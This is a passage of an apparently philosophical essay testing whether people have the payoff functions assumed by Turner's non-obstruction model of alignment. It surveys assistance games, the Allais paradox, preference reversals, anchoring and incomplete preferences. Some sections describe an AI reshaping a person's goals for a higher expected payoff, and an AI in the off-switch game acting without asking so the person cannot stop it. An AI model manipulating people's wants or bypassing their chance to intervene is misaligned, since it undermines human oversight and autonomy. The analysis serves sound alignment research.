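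One could also try to learn the planner from data. According to Hong and colleagues, Rohin Shah and others tried this in 2019, using people's behaviour across similar tasks, and concluded that it is difficult without prior knowledge of people's biases. In a 2021 study by Lawrence Chan, Andrew Critch and Anca Dragan, an observer who knew how a person was irrational could sometimes infer that person's goal better than they could infer a perfectly rational person's goal.

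### Assistance games

In an *assistance game*, a person and an AI act in the same environment and share one payoff function, which only the person knows at the start. The AI learns about the payoff function from the person's behaviour while helping them. This framework developed from cooperative inverse reinforcement learning.

Turner also models an AI that isn't given the person's goal, but evaluates it separately for every goal in S. An assistance game evaluates the AI only by the person's actual goal, usually written θ. Assistance games therefore depend on the possession assumption more heavily than any other approach discussed so far, since if Nina has no settled goal about smoking, there is no θ for the AI to learn.

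The AI gives each possible goal a probability, which it updates after each action the person takes. As *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) points out, the size of each update depends on the person's whole policy. Suppose an AI starts with a 50% probability that Nina wants to smoke. If it assumes that she buys cigarettes 90% of the time when she wants to smoke and 10% of the time when she doesn't, one purchase raises that probability to 90%, and a second raises it to about 99%. If it instead assumes that she is an addict who buys them 90% of the time either way, the probability stays at 50% however often she buys them, so the AI's conclusion depends almost entirely on the planner it assumes.

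Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues built an assistance game in a world based on the video game Minecraft (*AssistanceZero*, 2025). An AI helps a player build a house without having seen the design. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible designs, compared with fewer than 20 possible goals in earlier work. To train the AI, they needed a model of the player that takes the design as an input, which is a goal-conditioned policy like pol. They compared several models with real players. The last two columns of the table give the share of the house completed by a player building alone.

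| Model of the player | Prediction error | Built after 3 minutes | Built after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises reward, with some noise | 12.23 | 79% | 99% |
| Maximises reward by planning ahead | 6.85 | 82% | 100% |
| Imitates real players | 1.89 | 9% | 41% |
| Imitates real players and plans ahead | 1.98 | 26% | 75% |
| Real players | – | 25% | 80% |

The first model, which approximates a Boltzmann policy, predicted people's actions worst. The pure imitation model predicted individual actions best but built too slowly, apparently because small errors accumulated. Laidlaw and colleagues chose the combined model, and real players rated the resulting assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5 on average. An assistant trained to imitate an expert helper got 1.7, and a human expert got 4.0.

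So an AI can infer a very complicated goal and help with it. But there was a definite θ to infer because the researchers had given the players their goal, by showing them the finished house as a transparent blueprint. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that the method could later be used to train language models, with written task descriptions or software tests as the goals. This would also only require a person to have a definite goal for a particular task, which is a much weaker assumption than that they have one payoff function for their whole life.

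*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) lets the person's preference change from round to round. It gives the first efficient learning algorithms with a proven guarantee for repeated assistance games. Over many rounds, the average payoff approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have achieved. The paper also proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless a standard conjecture in complexity theory is false.

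The guarantee also requires the person to follow a particular learning algorithm and the assistant to see the payoff after each round. The sequence of preferences must be fixed before the game starts, so the assistant can't influence what the person will want. This excludes the kind of manipulation people worry about, in which an AI changes what they want. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that there are fundamental limits on what an assistant can learn if the sequence isn't fixed in advance.

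Armstrong and Mindermann describe one way this could happen. Suppose an AI can leave Nina alone, which is worth 10 to her, or reshape her so that she devotes herself to a very easy goal. Reshaping her would be worth 9 by her original goal, but 1,000 if her new behaviour reflects what she really wants. If the AI assigns the second possibility a probability of just 1%, the expected payoff from reshaping her is 0.01 × 1,000 + 0.99 × 9 = 18.91. This is more than 10, so the AI reshapes her.

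Assistance games are appealing partly because they seem to give an AI a reason to accept being switched off. In the original off-switch game (Dylan Hadfield-Menell and others, 2017), an AI that is unsure whether its plan is good lets a rational person decide, because the person knows the goal. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2025) shows that this can fail when the AI also knows something that the person doesn't.

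In one example, an AI has written code to delete some files. The person knows whether their computer runs an old or a new operating system, and the AI knows which of the two its code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code has a payoff of 0.

| Person's system | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 3 | −5 |
| New | −1 | 5 |

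If the AI always asks for permission, the person can't see which code it has written, so their best rule is to say yes only on the new system, which gives an average payoff of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The pair does better if the AI runs code for the old system without asking and asks only about code for the new one, which raises the average to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. Both players want the same thing and the person is perfectly rational, but the AI's best policy sometimes gives the person no chance to stop it. An AI that is uncertain about someone's goal therefore won't always defer to them, even if the goal is real.

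### Hidden goals and missing goals

Theorem 1 is compatible with people having goals. It applies to every agent, including a chess program whose author wrote a payoff of 1 for a win into the code. An observer who sees only the program's moves can explain them as those of a planner that has the goal of losing but always picks the worst move for that goal, even though the code contains the payoff for winning.

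Armstrong and Mindermann make a similar point with a poker player, Alice, who has a very strong hand. Her opponent Bob is playing so confidently that he might have the one hand that beats hers. Alice calls his bet. Perhaps she wants to win money and thinks, based on her cards, that she will probably win. Or perhaps she wants to flatter Bob by losing to him and thinks, based on his confidence, that she will probably lose. The two goals are exact opposites here, but they lead to the same action. If Alice were a computer program, we could read the code to see whether she calls when her estimated chance of winning is above a half or below it.

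This works only if the variable labelled "chance of winning" really represents her chance of winning. Brain activity isn't labelled, so finding a goal in it would require further assumptions about what it represents. But we would have much more evidence to base these assumptions on than behaviour alone, and they could turn out to be well supported.

Theorem 1 doesn't help to show that people have payoff functions, either. Every policy, even a thermostat's, has some reward function that fits it, so finding one that fits Nina is not evidence that she has payoffs.

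## Why is it unrealistic to say that people have payoff functions?

Turner called the possession assumption unrealistic but spent only one sentence on it. To test the assumption, we need to limit what payoffs can depend on, because otherwise some payoff function fits any behaviour. Economists usually attach payoffs to outcomes, such as how much money a person ends up with, and assume that people choose the gamble with the highest expected payoff. These assumptions rule out certain combinations of choices, which experimenters can look for.

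### Allais's two choices

Maurice Allais published the best-known of these combinations in 1953. The first choice is between A, 100 million francs for certain, and B, a 10% chance of 500 million, an 89% chance of 100 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The second is between C, an 11% chance of 100 million, and D, a 10% chance of 500 million. C and D otherwise pay nothing. Many people choose A and D.

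No payoff function over amounts of money is consistent with both preferences. Let getting nothing be worth 0, 100 million be worth 1 and 500 million be worth v. If someone prefers A to B, then 1 > 0.1v + 0.89, so v is less than 1.1. If they also prefer D to C, then 0.1v > 0.11, so v is more than 1.1.

The statistician Leonard Savage gave these answers himself when he first met the problem, and later decided that he had made a mistake. He imagined each gamble as a draw from 100 numbered tickets, with prizes here in millions of francs:

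| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| B | 0 | 500 | 100 |
| C | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 500 | 0 |

Tickets 12 to 100 pay the same under A as under B, and the same under C as under D. So only the first eleven tickets can matter to either choice, and on those A is the same as C and B is the same as D. Allais was not persuaded by this argument. Mongin (2019) recounts that Allais meant the example as an argument about how people should choose, and that it generally came to be used as an empirical refutation of expected utility only from the late 1970s.

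The evidence for the Allais paradox is weaker than its fame suggests. *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox* (Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko, 2022) reanalysed 81 experiments and concluded that the finding is fragile. A manuscript version lists results for 83. The table shows six of these, by John Conlisk (1989), Steffen Huck and Wieland Müller (2012), and Aurélien Baillon and colleagues (2016). "Reverse" means choosing B and C.

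| Experiment | People | Consistent | Allais pattern | Reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conlisk, imaginary millions | 236 | 50% | 44% | 7% |
| Conlisk, same gambles explained in three steps | 212 | 72% | 11% | 17% |
| Huck and Müller, Dutch public, imaginary millions | 401 | 51% | 34% | 16% |
| Huck and Müller, Dutch public, real prizes up to about $28 | 524 | 74% | 19% | 7% |
| Huck and Müller, students, real prizes up to about $28 | 74 | 92% | 7% | 1% |
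| Baillon and colleagues, real prizes up to about $23 | 155 | 41% | 3% | 56% |

Expected payoffs describe Huck and Müller's students very well. But the last row doesn't support the view that people have payoff functions, because the reverse pattern contradicts expected payoffs just as much as the Allais pattern does. The reverse pattern tends to appear when the risky option adds about as much chance of the worst prize as of the best. So the fragility of the Allais pattern is mainly a problem for theories that economists built to explain it. Conlisk's two versions raise a different problem for payoff functions over money. The gambles have the same prizes and probabilities, and therefore the same expected payoffs, but changing the explanation greatly changed what people chose.

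Some inconsistent answers must be slips, and slips can look like a violation even when the person has a payoff function. In Allais's other example, the common-ratio effect, people first choose between $3,000 for certain and an 80% chance of $4,000. The second choice divides both probabilities by four, so they choose between a 25% chance of $3,000 and a 20% chance of $4,000. Many people take the $3,000 in the first choice but the $4,000 gamble in the second. Suppose someone follows a Boltzmann policy and picks the sure option 73% of the time. Dividing the probabilities by four also divides the difference in expected payoff by four, so she picks the $3,000 option only 56% of the time in the second choice. An experimenter who compared the two percentages would report a violation, although the person's payoffs never changed.

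In 2024 McGranaghan and colleagues tried to avoid this bias by asking people to value gambles instead of choosing between them, and found no systematic common-ratio effect. Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, reply that valuations have biases of their own. They propose counting a violation only when the preferred option changes, meaning that the choice rate crosses 50%. The noisy chooser above would not count as a violation, since her choice rate stays above 50% both times. By this test, 41% of 143 earlier experiments show the common-ratio effect and 7% show its reverse. In McGranaghan and colleagues' data, each appears only 10% of the time. Echenique and Tserenjigmid attribute much of this difference to the gambles used, because earlier researchers had mostly chosen from a narrow range in which the effect is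 strong. People do violate expected utility, but the published experiments probably exaggerate how often they would do so with gambles that weren't selected to produce violations.

### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

A person who violates the independence axiom could still have a consistent ranking of gambles, though not one based on expected payoffs. But experiments on preference reversals give reason to doubt that people have a consistent ranking at all.

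In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered 173 students pairs of bets with nearly equal average winnings. In one pair, the safe bet had a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, while the long shot had a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. The students first chose between the bets in each pair. Later they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price they would sell each one for. 127 of the students put a higher price on the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet.

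Suppose Tom chooses the safe bet over the long shot, but would sell the safe bet for $3.50 and would want $5 for the long shot. If these prices are what the bets are worth to him, the long shot is as good as $5 and the safe bet is as good as $3.50. He should therefore prefer the long shot, but he chose the safe bet. The argument uses only transitivity and the assumption that he prefers more money to less.

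The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected poor experimental method. Their paper, *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), reports experiments they designed to discredit the psychologists' work as applied to economics. One group of students played for real money and another did not. When students chose the safe bet, they priced the long shot higher 56% of the time without real money and 70% of the time with it. The opposite reversal, choosing the long shot but pricing the safe bet higher, occurred only 11 to 13% of the time, so random slips can't easily explain the difference.

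Grether and Plott used a procedure in which the participant names a minimum price, the experimenter draws an offer at random, and the participant sells at that offer if it is high enough. People who satisfy the independence axiom do best to name their true minimum, because a false price can only lose a good sale or force a bad one. For anyone else, the true minimum may not be the best price to name, so some reversals might come from violating independence, as the Allais choices do, rather than from intransitive preferences. People who reverse for this reason still wouldn't be maximizing the expected value of a payoff function.

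Reversals also become less common in some settings. They survived Grether and Plott's changes of method, but James Cox and Grether reduced them in 1996 by having people trade bets repeatedly in auctions (Collins and James, 2015). In 1990 Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman traced about two-thirds of the reversals to people overpricing long shots, and only about a tenth to circular choices. So most people's choices may be consistent with each other, and so may their prices, even when the choices and prices disagree. A machine inferring Tom's preferences would conclude that he prefers the safe bet if it used his choices, and the long shot if it used his prices. Many economists would call the prices mistakes, but that is a judgement about Tom that we can't get from his choices and prices alone.

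### Prices from a social security number

Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec argue in *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003) that people often don't have a value for a thing until somebody asks, rather than having one and reporting it badly. They showed six products to 55 business students, who first wrote whether they would buy each for a dollar price equal to the last two digits of their social security number. The students then stated the most they would pay for each. A random draw decided whether a student actually bought a product on these terms, so the answers had consequences. The table shows the average maximum prices for students whose last two digits were in the lowest and highest fifths.

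| Product | Lowest digits | Highest digits |
|---|---|---|
| Cordless keyboard | $16.09 | $55.64 |
| Cordless trackball | $8.64 | $26.18 |
| Rare wine | $11.73 | $37.55 |
| Average wine | $8.64 | $27.91 |

The digits had a large effect on the prices but hardly any on the ranking. More than 95% of the students valued the keyboard above the trackball and the better wine above the ordinary one.

Ariely and colleagues explain this with a student whose number ends in 25. Before the experiment, she has only a vague range for what she would pay for each wine, say $5 to $30 for the average one and $10 to $50 for the rare one. Since $25 falls inside both ranges, her preferences don't settle whether she should buy either wine at that price. Suppose she says yes to the average wine. That answer sets a precedent, and since the rare wine is better, she must be willing to pay at least $25 for it too. All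 her later answers are consistent with each other, but they depend on a first answer that could easily have been no.

Unfamiliarity with the product doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. In another experiment, 132 people listened to an unpleasant 30-second tone, so they all knew exactly what it was like, and then said how much they would need to be paid to hear it again for various lengths of time. Those who had first considered an offer of 50 cents wanted about 60 cents on average, while those who had first considered 10 cents wanted about 40.

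The size of this effect on ordinary purchases is uncertain. In *Replicating anchoring effects*, Collins quotes a later study in which Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis used the same manipulation and found very weak effects on the prices of common goods and none on simple lotteries. A recent meta-analysis, *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, finds a large average effect of about 0.8 standard deviations across 2,601 effect sizes, but these include judgements of every kind, such as guesses about facts. It also finds smaller effects or none when people only see a number in passing.

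Even a modest effect would matter for the model, because calculating an expected payoff requires more than a stable ranking of wines. It also requires the sizes of the gaps between them, and these changed with the digits. The experiment also makes consistent choices weaker evidence that somebody has a payoff function, since they may only be remembering what they said a minute ago and sticking to it.

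### Options that nobody can rank

The experiments so far concern people who give an answer. A different problem arises when a person has thought carefully and still doesn't prefer either option.

Suppose Maya can keep her office job or teach at the village school. The office pays better and the work is interesting. The school would let her know the children and walk home for lunch. She doesn't prefer either job. The school then offers an extra $100 a year. She prefers this to the school's first offer, but she still doesn't prefer it to the office job. So the two jobs weren't exactly as good as each other to begin with, because if they had been, any improvement to the school job would have made her prefer it.

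Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument. If the office and the school each had a payoff of 5, the improved school job would have a payoff slightly above 5, and Maya would have to prefer it to the office. If their payoffs differed, she would already have to prefer one of them. So no assignment of numbers fits all three of her attitudes. Her preferences violate completeness, and *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) calls this a "preferential gap". The paper's example is a choice between living in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and emigrating to a country with material security but no political freedom.

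Maya may prefer one of the jobs without having worked out which. This is plausible for jobs, since she can't know how either would turn out. The philosopher Ruth Chang answered this objection with a simpler case, in which someone tastes a cup of coffee and a cup of tea. She knows how both taste, prefers neither, and would still prefer neither if the tea were slightly more fragrant. It is hard to see what further fact she could be missing. John Broome thinks such cases involve vagueness, so that it is indeterminate which option is better. This wouldn't support the possession assumption, because her exact payoffs would then be indeterminate too.

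It is hard to detect a gap in someone's preferences from their behaviour alone. Maya will take one of the jobs, and if we could repeat the choice many times, she might take each about half the time, with or without the extra $100. Someone who had precise payoffs but chose noisily would do much the same. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues nevertheless cite experiments by Cettolin and Riedl (2019) and Nielsen and Rigotti (2023) as evidence that real people have incomplete preferences.

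The threat of exploitation doesn't show that Maya must have a payoff function or ought to get one. Some theorists argue that a rational person would fill the gaps in her preferences, because others could exploit them. Maya has no preference between the office job and either school job, so she could swap the improved school job for the office job, then swap that for the original school job, losing $100 a year. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues explain that she can avoid this loss by never accepting something worse than an option she has already turned down, a simple rule suggested by Elliott Thornley's work. Having given up the improved school job, she would then refuse the original one.

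Gaps in people's preferences also count against the representation assumption. Being a good parent is a single goal, but it includes both protecting a child and letting them take risks. A parent may be unable to rank two childhoods that differ in these respects, but a payoff function for the goal would have to rank them.

### Values that change

At 25 Maya wants to travel and can't imagine caring about a garden. By 60 she may care a lot about the garden and be glad she bought the house. If she has a payoff function at each age, it isn't clear which one is hers.

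A person who learns that she dislikes crowds may have had the same tastes all along, and an observer could treat her early choices as guesses about a fixed payoff function. Better information can explain other changes in what people want. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept both explanations but think that some changes fit neither, because the later values are no better informed than the earlier ones. People's values drift, or they deliberately take up a way of life in order to come to value it, or they learn to want only what an oppressive situation allows them.

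One could combine Maya's payoffs at different ages into a single function. Suppose a life of travel is worth 10 to her at 25 and 3 at 60, and a settled life is worth 2 at 25 and 9 at 60. With equal weights, travel wins 6.5 to 5.5. If her older self counts twice as much, the settled life wins about 6.7 to 5.3. Choosing the weights is a substantive decision about how she should live, and it requires a common scale for the two ages. Maya may have no view on the weights at 25, and her view may be different at 60.

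This hardly matters for a task as short as a ferry crossing, because nobody's deepest values change in that time. Most people's values will also be fairly stable over Turner's horizon of a year. The exceptions are people who have a child, convert to a religion or fall seriously ill.

### Preferences as something people make

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues use gaps and changing values in a wider argument against what they call the "preferentist" approach to AI alignment. On this approach, people roughly maximise a utility function, being rational means maximising expected utility, and an AI is aligned with someone if it satisfies that person's preferences, or with several people if it satisfies some aggregate of their preferences.

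Their central objection is that preferences depend on more basic reasons. Saying that Maya prefers the school leaves out whether she finds the work worthwhile, feels that she owes something to the village, or is tired of the ferry. These reasons determine what she would want in a new situation. If the village built a second school where she knew none of the children, we couldn't tell from her preference alone whether she would want to teach there. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that people evaluate options by several distinct standards, then try to weigh the results against each other in a way that depends on the context before deciding. When they can't weigh the results, there is a gap in their preferences.

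The anchoring results fit this picture well, since a number on a form might easily influence how people weigh their reasons when those reasons don't settle the answer. But the results don't prove the picture is right, and a defender of payoff functions could treat each standard as one component of a single function. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that this assumes people can always trade the standards off against each other, which is the point in dispute.

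They accept payoff functions for some narrow tasks. When people buy groceries, plan a trip or check mathematics homework, they think people are usually willing to weigh cost against quality or time against comfort, and a reward function can describe the result. They object to using such functions to describe a whole person over a long period, and they would align a general assistant with the standards of a good assistant instead of with its user's preferences. They describe the paper as a broad critical review rather than a decisive argument for any one thesis. I think the case against a lifelong payoff function is its strongest part, because it requires only that people have a few real gaps in their preferences or changes in their values. The claim that preferences always derive from reasons is much more ambitious.

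### Nearly consistent choices

Still, people's choices are often surprisingly orderly. In 2014, Choi, Kariv, Müller and Silverman published an experiment in which 1,182 Dutch adults each made 25 choices. In each choice, a person divided a budget between two accounts, and a computer then paid out one of the accounts, chosen with equal probability. The exchange rate between the accounts varied from choice to choice.

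Suppose Maya has 60 to spend on red and blue tokens. When red tokens cost 1 and blue tokens cost 2, she spends it all on 10 red and 25 blue. When red tokens cost 2 and blue tokens cost 1, she spends it all on 25 red and 10 blue. Her choices are inconsistent because each time she rejects the bundle she chooses the other time, even though it would cost her only 45.

The economist Sydney Afriat proved that choices free of such cycles always fit some utility function in which more is better. He also devised a score for choices that contain some cycles, which is the fraction to which we must shrink the budgets before the cycles disappear. Perfect consistency scores 1, Maya scores 45/60, or 0.75, and the Dutch participants averaged 0.88. Among the participants, a score one standard deviation higher went with 15 to 19% more household wealth, which suggests that the score measures something that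 matters outside the laboratory.

This is evidence that a utility function can describe people's choices fairly well, at least within one sitting and one kind of decision. It is weaker evidence for the payoff functions in Turner's model, because Afriat's test requires only a consistent ranking of bundles, and someone can pass it while violating the independence axiom. A person who always put everything in the red account would score a perfect 1, as Choi and colleagues point out, although putting everything in blue would be plainly better whenever blue was cheaper. The students who priced wine by their social security numbers would probably have passed a similar test.

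### What "having" a payoff function could mean

Whether any of these results refutes the possession assumption depends on what the assumption says about a person. There are at least three readings.

On a behaviourist reading, a payoff function only summarises choices. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defended this view of economics in 2008, arguing that economic models contain no claims about the brain, so facts about the brain can't refute them. But the experiments above record choices, so they can. A behaviourist can reply that an inexact summary may still be useful, and for a particular kind of choice it often is. But Tom's choices and his prices have different summaries, so on this reading he has a separate function for each setting and no overall function. This reading also has trouble separating what he wants from how well he pursues it, which is what pol is for.

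On a mentalist reading, payoffs are something in the mind that helps cause choices. Some neuroscience supports this. In 2006 Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad recorded neurons in monkeys that were choosing between juices, and found that some neurons' firing tracked the value of the chosen juice, whatever its type. Padoa-Schioppa later found that the firing adapts to the range of values currently available, so the same juice can produce different signals in different sessions. Brains may well compute values when a choice comes up. But it is a much larger claim that they store a single function covering every way a life could go, and the anchoring experiments are the most direct evidence against it.

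The idealised reading is the hardest to refute. The economist John Harsanyi distinguished people's actual preferences from the "true" preferences they would have if they knew the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and were in a suitable state of mind. On this reading, Savage's first answers to Allais were an error, and he revealed his true payoff function once he had drawn up the tickets. This reading also fits Turner's argument that engineers don't know our objective, since nobody knows what they would want after ideal reflection.

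But careful reflection might not lead everyone to a payoff function. Allais reflected on his example for decades and kept his answers. Reflection might also leave Maya's gap between the school and the office unchanged, and if she can avoid exploitation, she has made no mistake that reflection would need to correct. If the order in which she hears the arguments affects her conclusions, as a first price affects later ones, then she has several possible idealised functions rather than one. And a payoff function that she would have under better conditions is not one that she has now. The idealised reading is coherent and may be true for some people and some questions, but the claim that everybody has exactly one such function goes well beyond the evidence.

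### Payoffs over whole histories

Another, purely technical way to save the possession assumption is to let payoffs depend on more than the outcome. Getting nothing after turning down a guaranteed 100 million francs is surely worse than getting nothing in a gamble that would probably have paid nothing anyway. If getting nothing with that regret has a payoff of −5, and 500 million has a payoff of 1.5, then B is worth 0.15 + 0.89 − 0.05 = 0.99, just below A's 1, while D is worth 0.15 and C only 0.11. Choosing A and D then maximises expected payoff.

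Turner's model allows this, because each ending stands for a whole path through the game. The repair is also sensible, because people do feel regret and we can test whether it explains their choices, for instance by checking whether they choose differently when they will never learn what they missed. Some ordinary goals also need payoffs of this kind. For example, whether Maya has kept a promise depends on what she said last week as well as on what happens today.

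The mathematics doesn't limit which payoffs we can add to fit a person's behaviour. We can add one payoff for choosing the safe bet when asked to choose and another for overpricing the long shot when asked for a price. We can make $56 the right amount for someone to pay for a keyboard after they write down a high number. If payoffs may depend on the whole history in any way, every policy maximises some payoff function, by the same construction that gave a thermostat a reward function. As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note, even an agent that does nothing maximises some utility function.

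This makes the possession assumption true by making it compatible with any behaviour, so it no longer has any content about people and can't help to predict what they do. It also implies that people never make mistakes. Tom's false belief about the ferry doesn't lower his payoff, because his payoff function rewards driving over the bridge.

The effect on non-obstruction is worse. Let P give 1 to every history in which Maya does what her actual policy prescribes, and 0 to every other history. She gets 1 if the AI is off, and she still gets 1 if someone switches on an AI that locks her in her house, since she will do whatever her policy prescribes in that situation. No AI can obstruct this goal. We could instead give 1 only to the exact history that would have happened without the AI, but then an AI that cured her of a painful disease would obstruct her as badly as one that killed her.

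## Which conclusions survive if people have no payoff function?

If the assumption that people have payoff functions is false or empty, Turner's model describes a person who doesn't exist. The model may still be useful, just as frictionless planes are useful in physics. That depends on what role the false part plays in the model and whether the conclusions depend on it.

### The "as if" defence

The best-known defence of false assumptions comes from the economist Milton Friedman, who argued in a 1953 essay that we should judge a theory by its predictions and not by how realistic its assumptions are. The formula s = ½gt² gives the distance a body falls in a vacuum, but it is also almost exactly right for a compact ball dropped from a roof, though not for a feather. Friedman also imagined a theory that the leaves of a tree are positioned as if each one deliberately sought the most sunlight.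 The theory correctly predicts where leaves grow densest, even though leaves don't deliberately seek anything. He thought firms behave as if they maximised profit, because those that come nowhere near doing so go out of business. An economist could likewise argue that people behave as if they had payoff functions, whether or not they do.

Mäki points out in *Unrealistic assumptions and unnecessary confusions* that the ball and the leaves are different cases, because the ball falls as if gravity, a real force, were the only one acting on it, while the leaves grow as if they had plans, which are fictional. Mäki also rejects Friedman's comparison between the vacuum and profit. Assuming a vacuum removes a minor influence, whereas assuming that firms seek profit includes the main one. The true counterpart of the vacuum is the assumption that firms have no motive except profit, which could be false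 even if firms do seek profit.

Mäki builds on the philosopher Alan Musgrave's suggestion that a harmless false assumption often stands in for a true one. Someone who calculates the ball's fall "in a vacuum" means that the air makes too little difference to matter, which is true of the ball but not the feather.

Other critics doubt that past predictions are enough to judge a theory by. Daniel Hausman compared Friedman's rule to buying a used car after a test drive without looking under the hood. Picchio, in *When the "Realism of Assumptions" Mattered*, finds an example in Friedman's own career. In the 1960s, on the usual account, economists relied on the Phillips curve, a pattern in which unemployment was low when inflation was high, and thought governments could lower unemployment by accepting higher inflation. The curve had predicted well, so by his own rule Friedman had no reason to look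 at what workers believed. But he did, and argued in 1968 that the curve would break down because it depended on workers mistaking higher wages for higher purchasing power, and they would eventually notice. Inflation and unemployment then rose together in the recession of 1973–75.

The "as if" defence fits Turner's model badly. Turner doesn't use the human payoff function to predict anybody's behaviour, so the model has no record of successful predictions to support it. Even a good record would be weak support, since a powerful AI could change people's circumstances far more than a new inflation policy does. It is more useful to ask Musgrave's question of each conclusion: would it make any difference if the person had no payoff function?

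Michael Weisberg (2007), in *Three Kinds of Idealization*, describes three ways scientists deliberately distort their theories. In a Galilean idealisation, they simplify a problem to make it manageable and intend to restore the missing detail later. In a minimalist one, they keep only the factors that matter most. They can also use several conflicting models, each for a different purpose. Turner wanted to understand two-player games first, which sounds Galilean. A minimalist reading would require a payoff function to be one of the main causes of what people do over a lifetime, and the evidence for that is poor.

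*Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality* describes Ernan McMullin's view that Galilean idealisations are harmless as long as scientists can, at least in principle, replace them. Luo and Chua (2026) argue that philosophers' standard account of this replacement is itself too idealised, and that looser connections to more realistic theories can also justify a model. That is encouraging for Turner, because nobody has a complete theory of human motivation to replace the payoff function. We can still replace it with something weaker and see which conclusions change.

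### Kepler's laws and Shah's objection

When Collman objected that non-obstruction would rule out good AIs, Turner replied that it is no more an approach to solving alignment than Kepler's laws are an approach to going to the moon. The comparison doesn't help against someone who doubts the description. People trust Kepler's laws because planets move very nearly as the laws describe, but an account of what is good for people could be mistaken even if nobody builds anything with it.

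Rohin Shah's objection was about the AI rather than the person. He thought the frame was useful mainly if the danger is an AI that maximises the wrong utility function, since it would then make sense to look for ways to keep the attainable utility landscape from becoming spiky. He didn't much like this view of the danger, though he suspected he was in the minority.

Turner asked why that mattered, since the analysis looks only at the consequences of the AI's policy. Shah agreed that the analysis wasn't wrong for other kinds of AI, but said it wasn't that useful for them. He cared a lot about designing an AI that tries to help in whatever environment it ends up in, and he saw little room in the utility-maximising picture for the advantage of such a design. Turner answered that the frame does help explain the advantage, because the effects of a capable AI that is honestly trying to help depend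 less on details of the game that we might get wrong. But Turner admitted that this meant reasoning at a higher level than the published model. Turner also had a broader view of the danger than Shah supposed, and saw a wrong objective as only one of the reasons a trained system might do harm.

Turner is right about the definition, since we could work out whether a new ferry operator left Maya worse off without asking what the operator was maximising. But each such result applies to only one game. Knowing that an assistant hands back the choice of breakfast tells us little about what it would do with somebody's savings, and Shah wanted a reason to expect good behaviour there too. Neither addressed whether the person has a payoff function, so that still needs checking.

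### What each conclusion needs

The table shows what five of Turner's conclusions require. "Own payoff function" is the possession assumption.

| Conclusion | Payoff function for each goal | Policy for each goal | Own payoff function | Common scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switching the AI on lowers attainable utility for no goal in S | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Buying blue shoes whatever you wanted suggests manipulation | No | Yes | No | No |
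| We should hedge because we don't know our objective | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| An AI raises or lowers a person's average power | Yes | Yes | No | Usually |
| Corrigibility's benefits are really a form of alignment | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The goal-by-goal comparison still holds if people have no payoff function, as the ferry example suggested. But Maya must have a payoff function, and it must be in S, for "no goal in S suffers" to imply that she doesn't suffer.

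The shoe-shopping test needs even less. We can work out what somebody would buy if they had wanted red, blue or brown shoes without using any numbers. Turner makes the broader point using mutual information, a measure of how much we learn about one thing by observing another. In the pancake game, if the three goals are equally likely and the AI hands back the choice, we can tell from the ending which goal the person had, so we learn log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. If the AI always picks pancakes, we learn 0 bits from the ending.

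For a person to control an outcome, there must be some mutual information between their tastes and the outcome, but that isn't enough. If a shop assistant always sold people the colour they liked least, their purchases could carry just as much information about their tastes. To see what is wrong with this, we need to know which outcomes are better for each taste, though a simple ranking would do.

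The test is also of little use for a person who walks into the shop with no taste in shoes. It compares people with definite tastes, who are probably harder to influence. The students whose social security numbers affected what they would pay for wine started with only a vague idea of its value. Any adviser may shape such a person's answer, and "what you wanted at first" doesn't identify a colour that the adviser should have respected.

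Hedging against ignorance of our objective is much harder to justify if we don't have one. An engineer might be 70% confident that Maya's objective is long hours and 30% confident that it is punctuality. If she has no such objective, there is no right answer for the engineer to be uncertain about, and learning more about her won't bring either probability to 100%.

There are other reasons to want an AI that suits many goals. Different people will use it, and the same person will want different things on different days. *Corrigibility Transformation* also mentions that corrigibility allows for changes in human preferences. These reasons don't require anyone to have a hidden payoff function, and they allow a narrower S. It only has to include goals that people might actually come to have, whereas a hedge against not knowing our true objective has to include whatever that objective might be,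 however strange. It is also easier to say what people would do for goals in the narrower set.

Only some conclusions about averages over goals survive. Turner observes that an AI that is non-obstructive for S can't reduce a person's average ability to achieve the goals in S, whatever weights we give them. This is true even if the goals have no common scale. The AI doesn't reduce the person's ability to achieve any goal in S, so the average can't fall, and rescaling a goal doesn't turn a gain into a loss.

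The problem arises when an AI helps with some goals and sets back others. Switching on the pancake AI changed attainable utility by +6 for P1, −7 for P2 and −4 for P3, an average loss of about 1.7. Multiplying all the payoffs for P1 by 10 leaves the goal unchanged, but the changes become +60, −7 and −4, an average gain of about 16.3. The same AI therefore counts as taking power away or giving it depending only on the units used for P1's payoffs.

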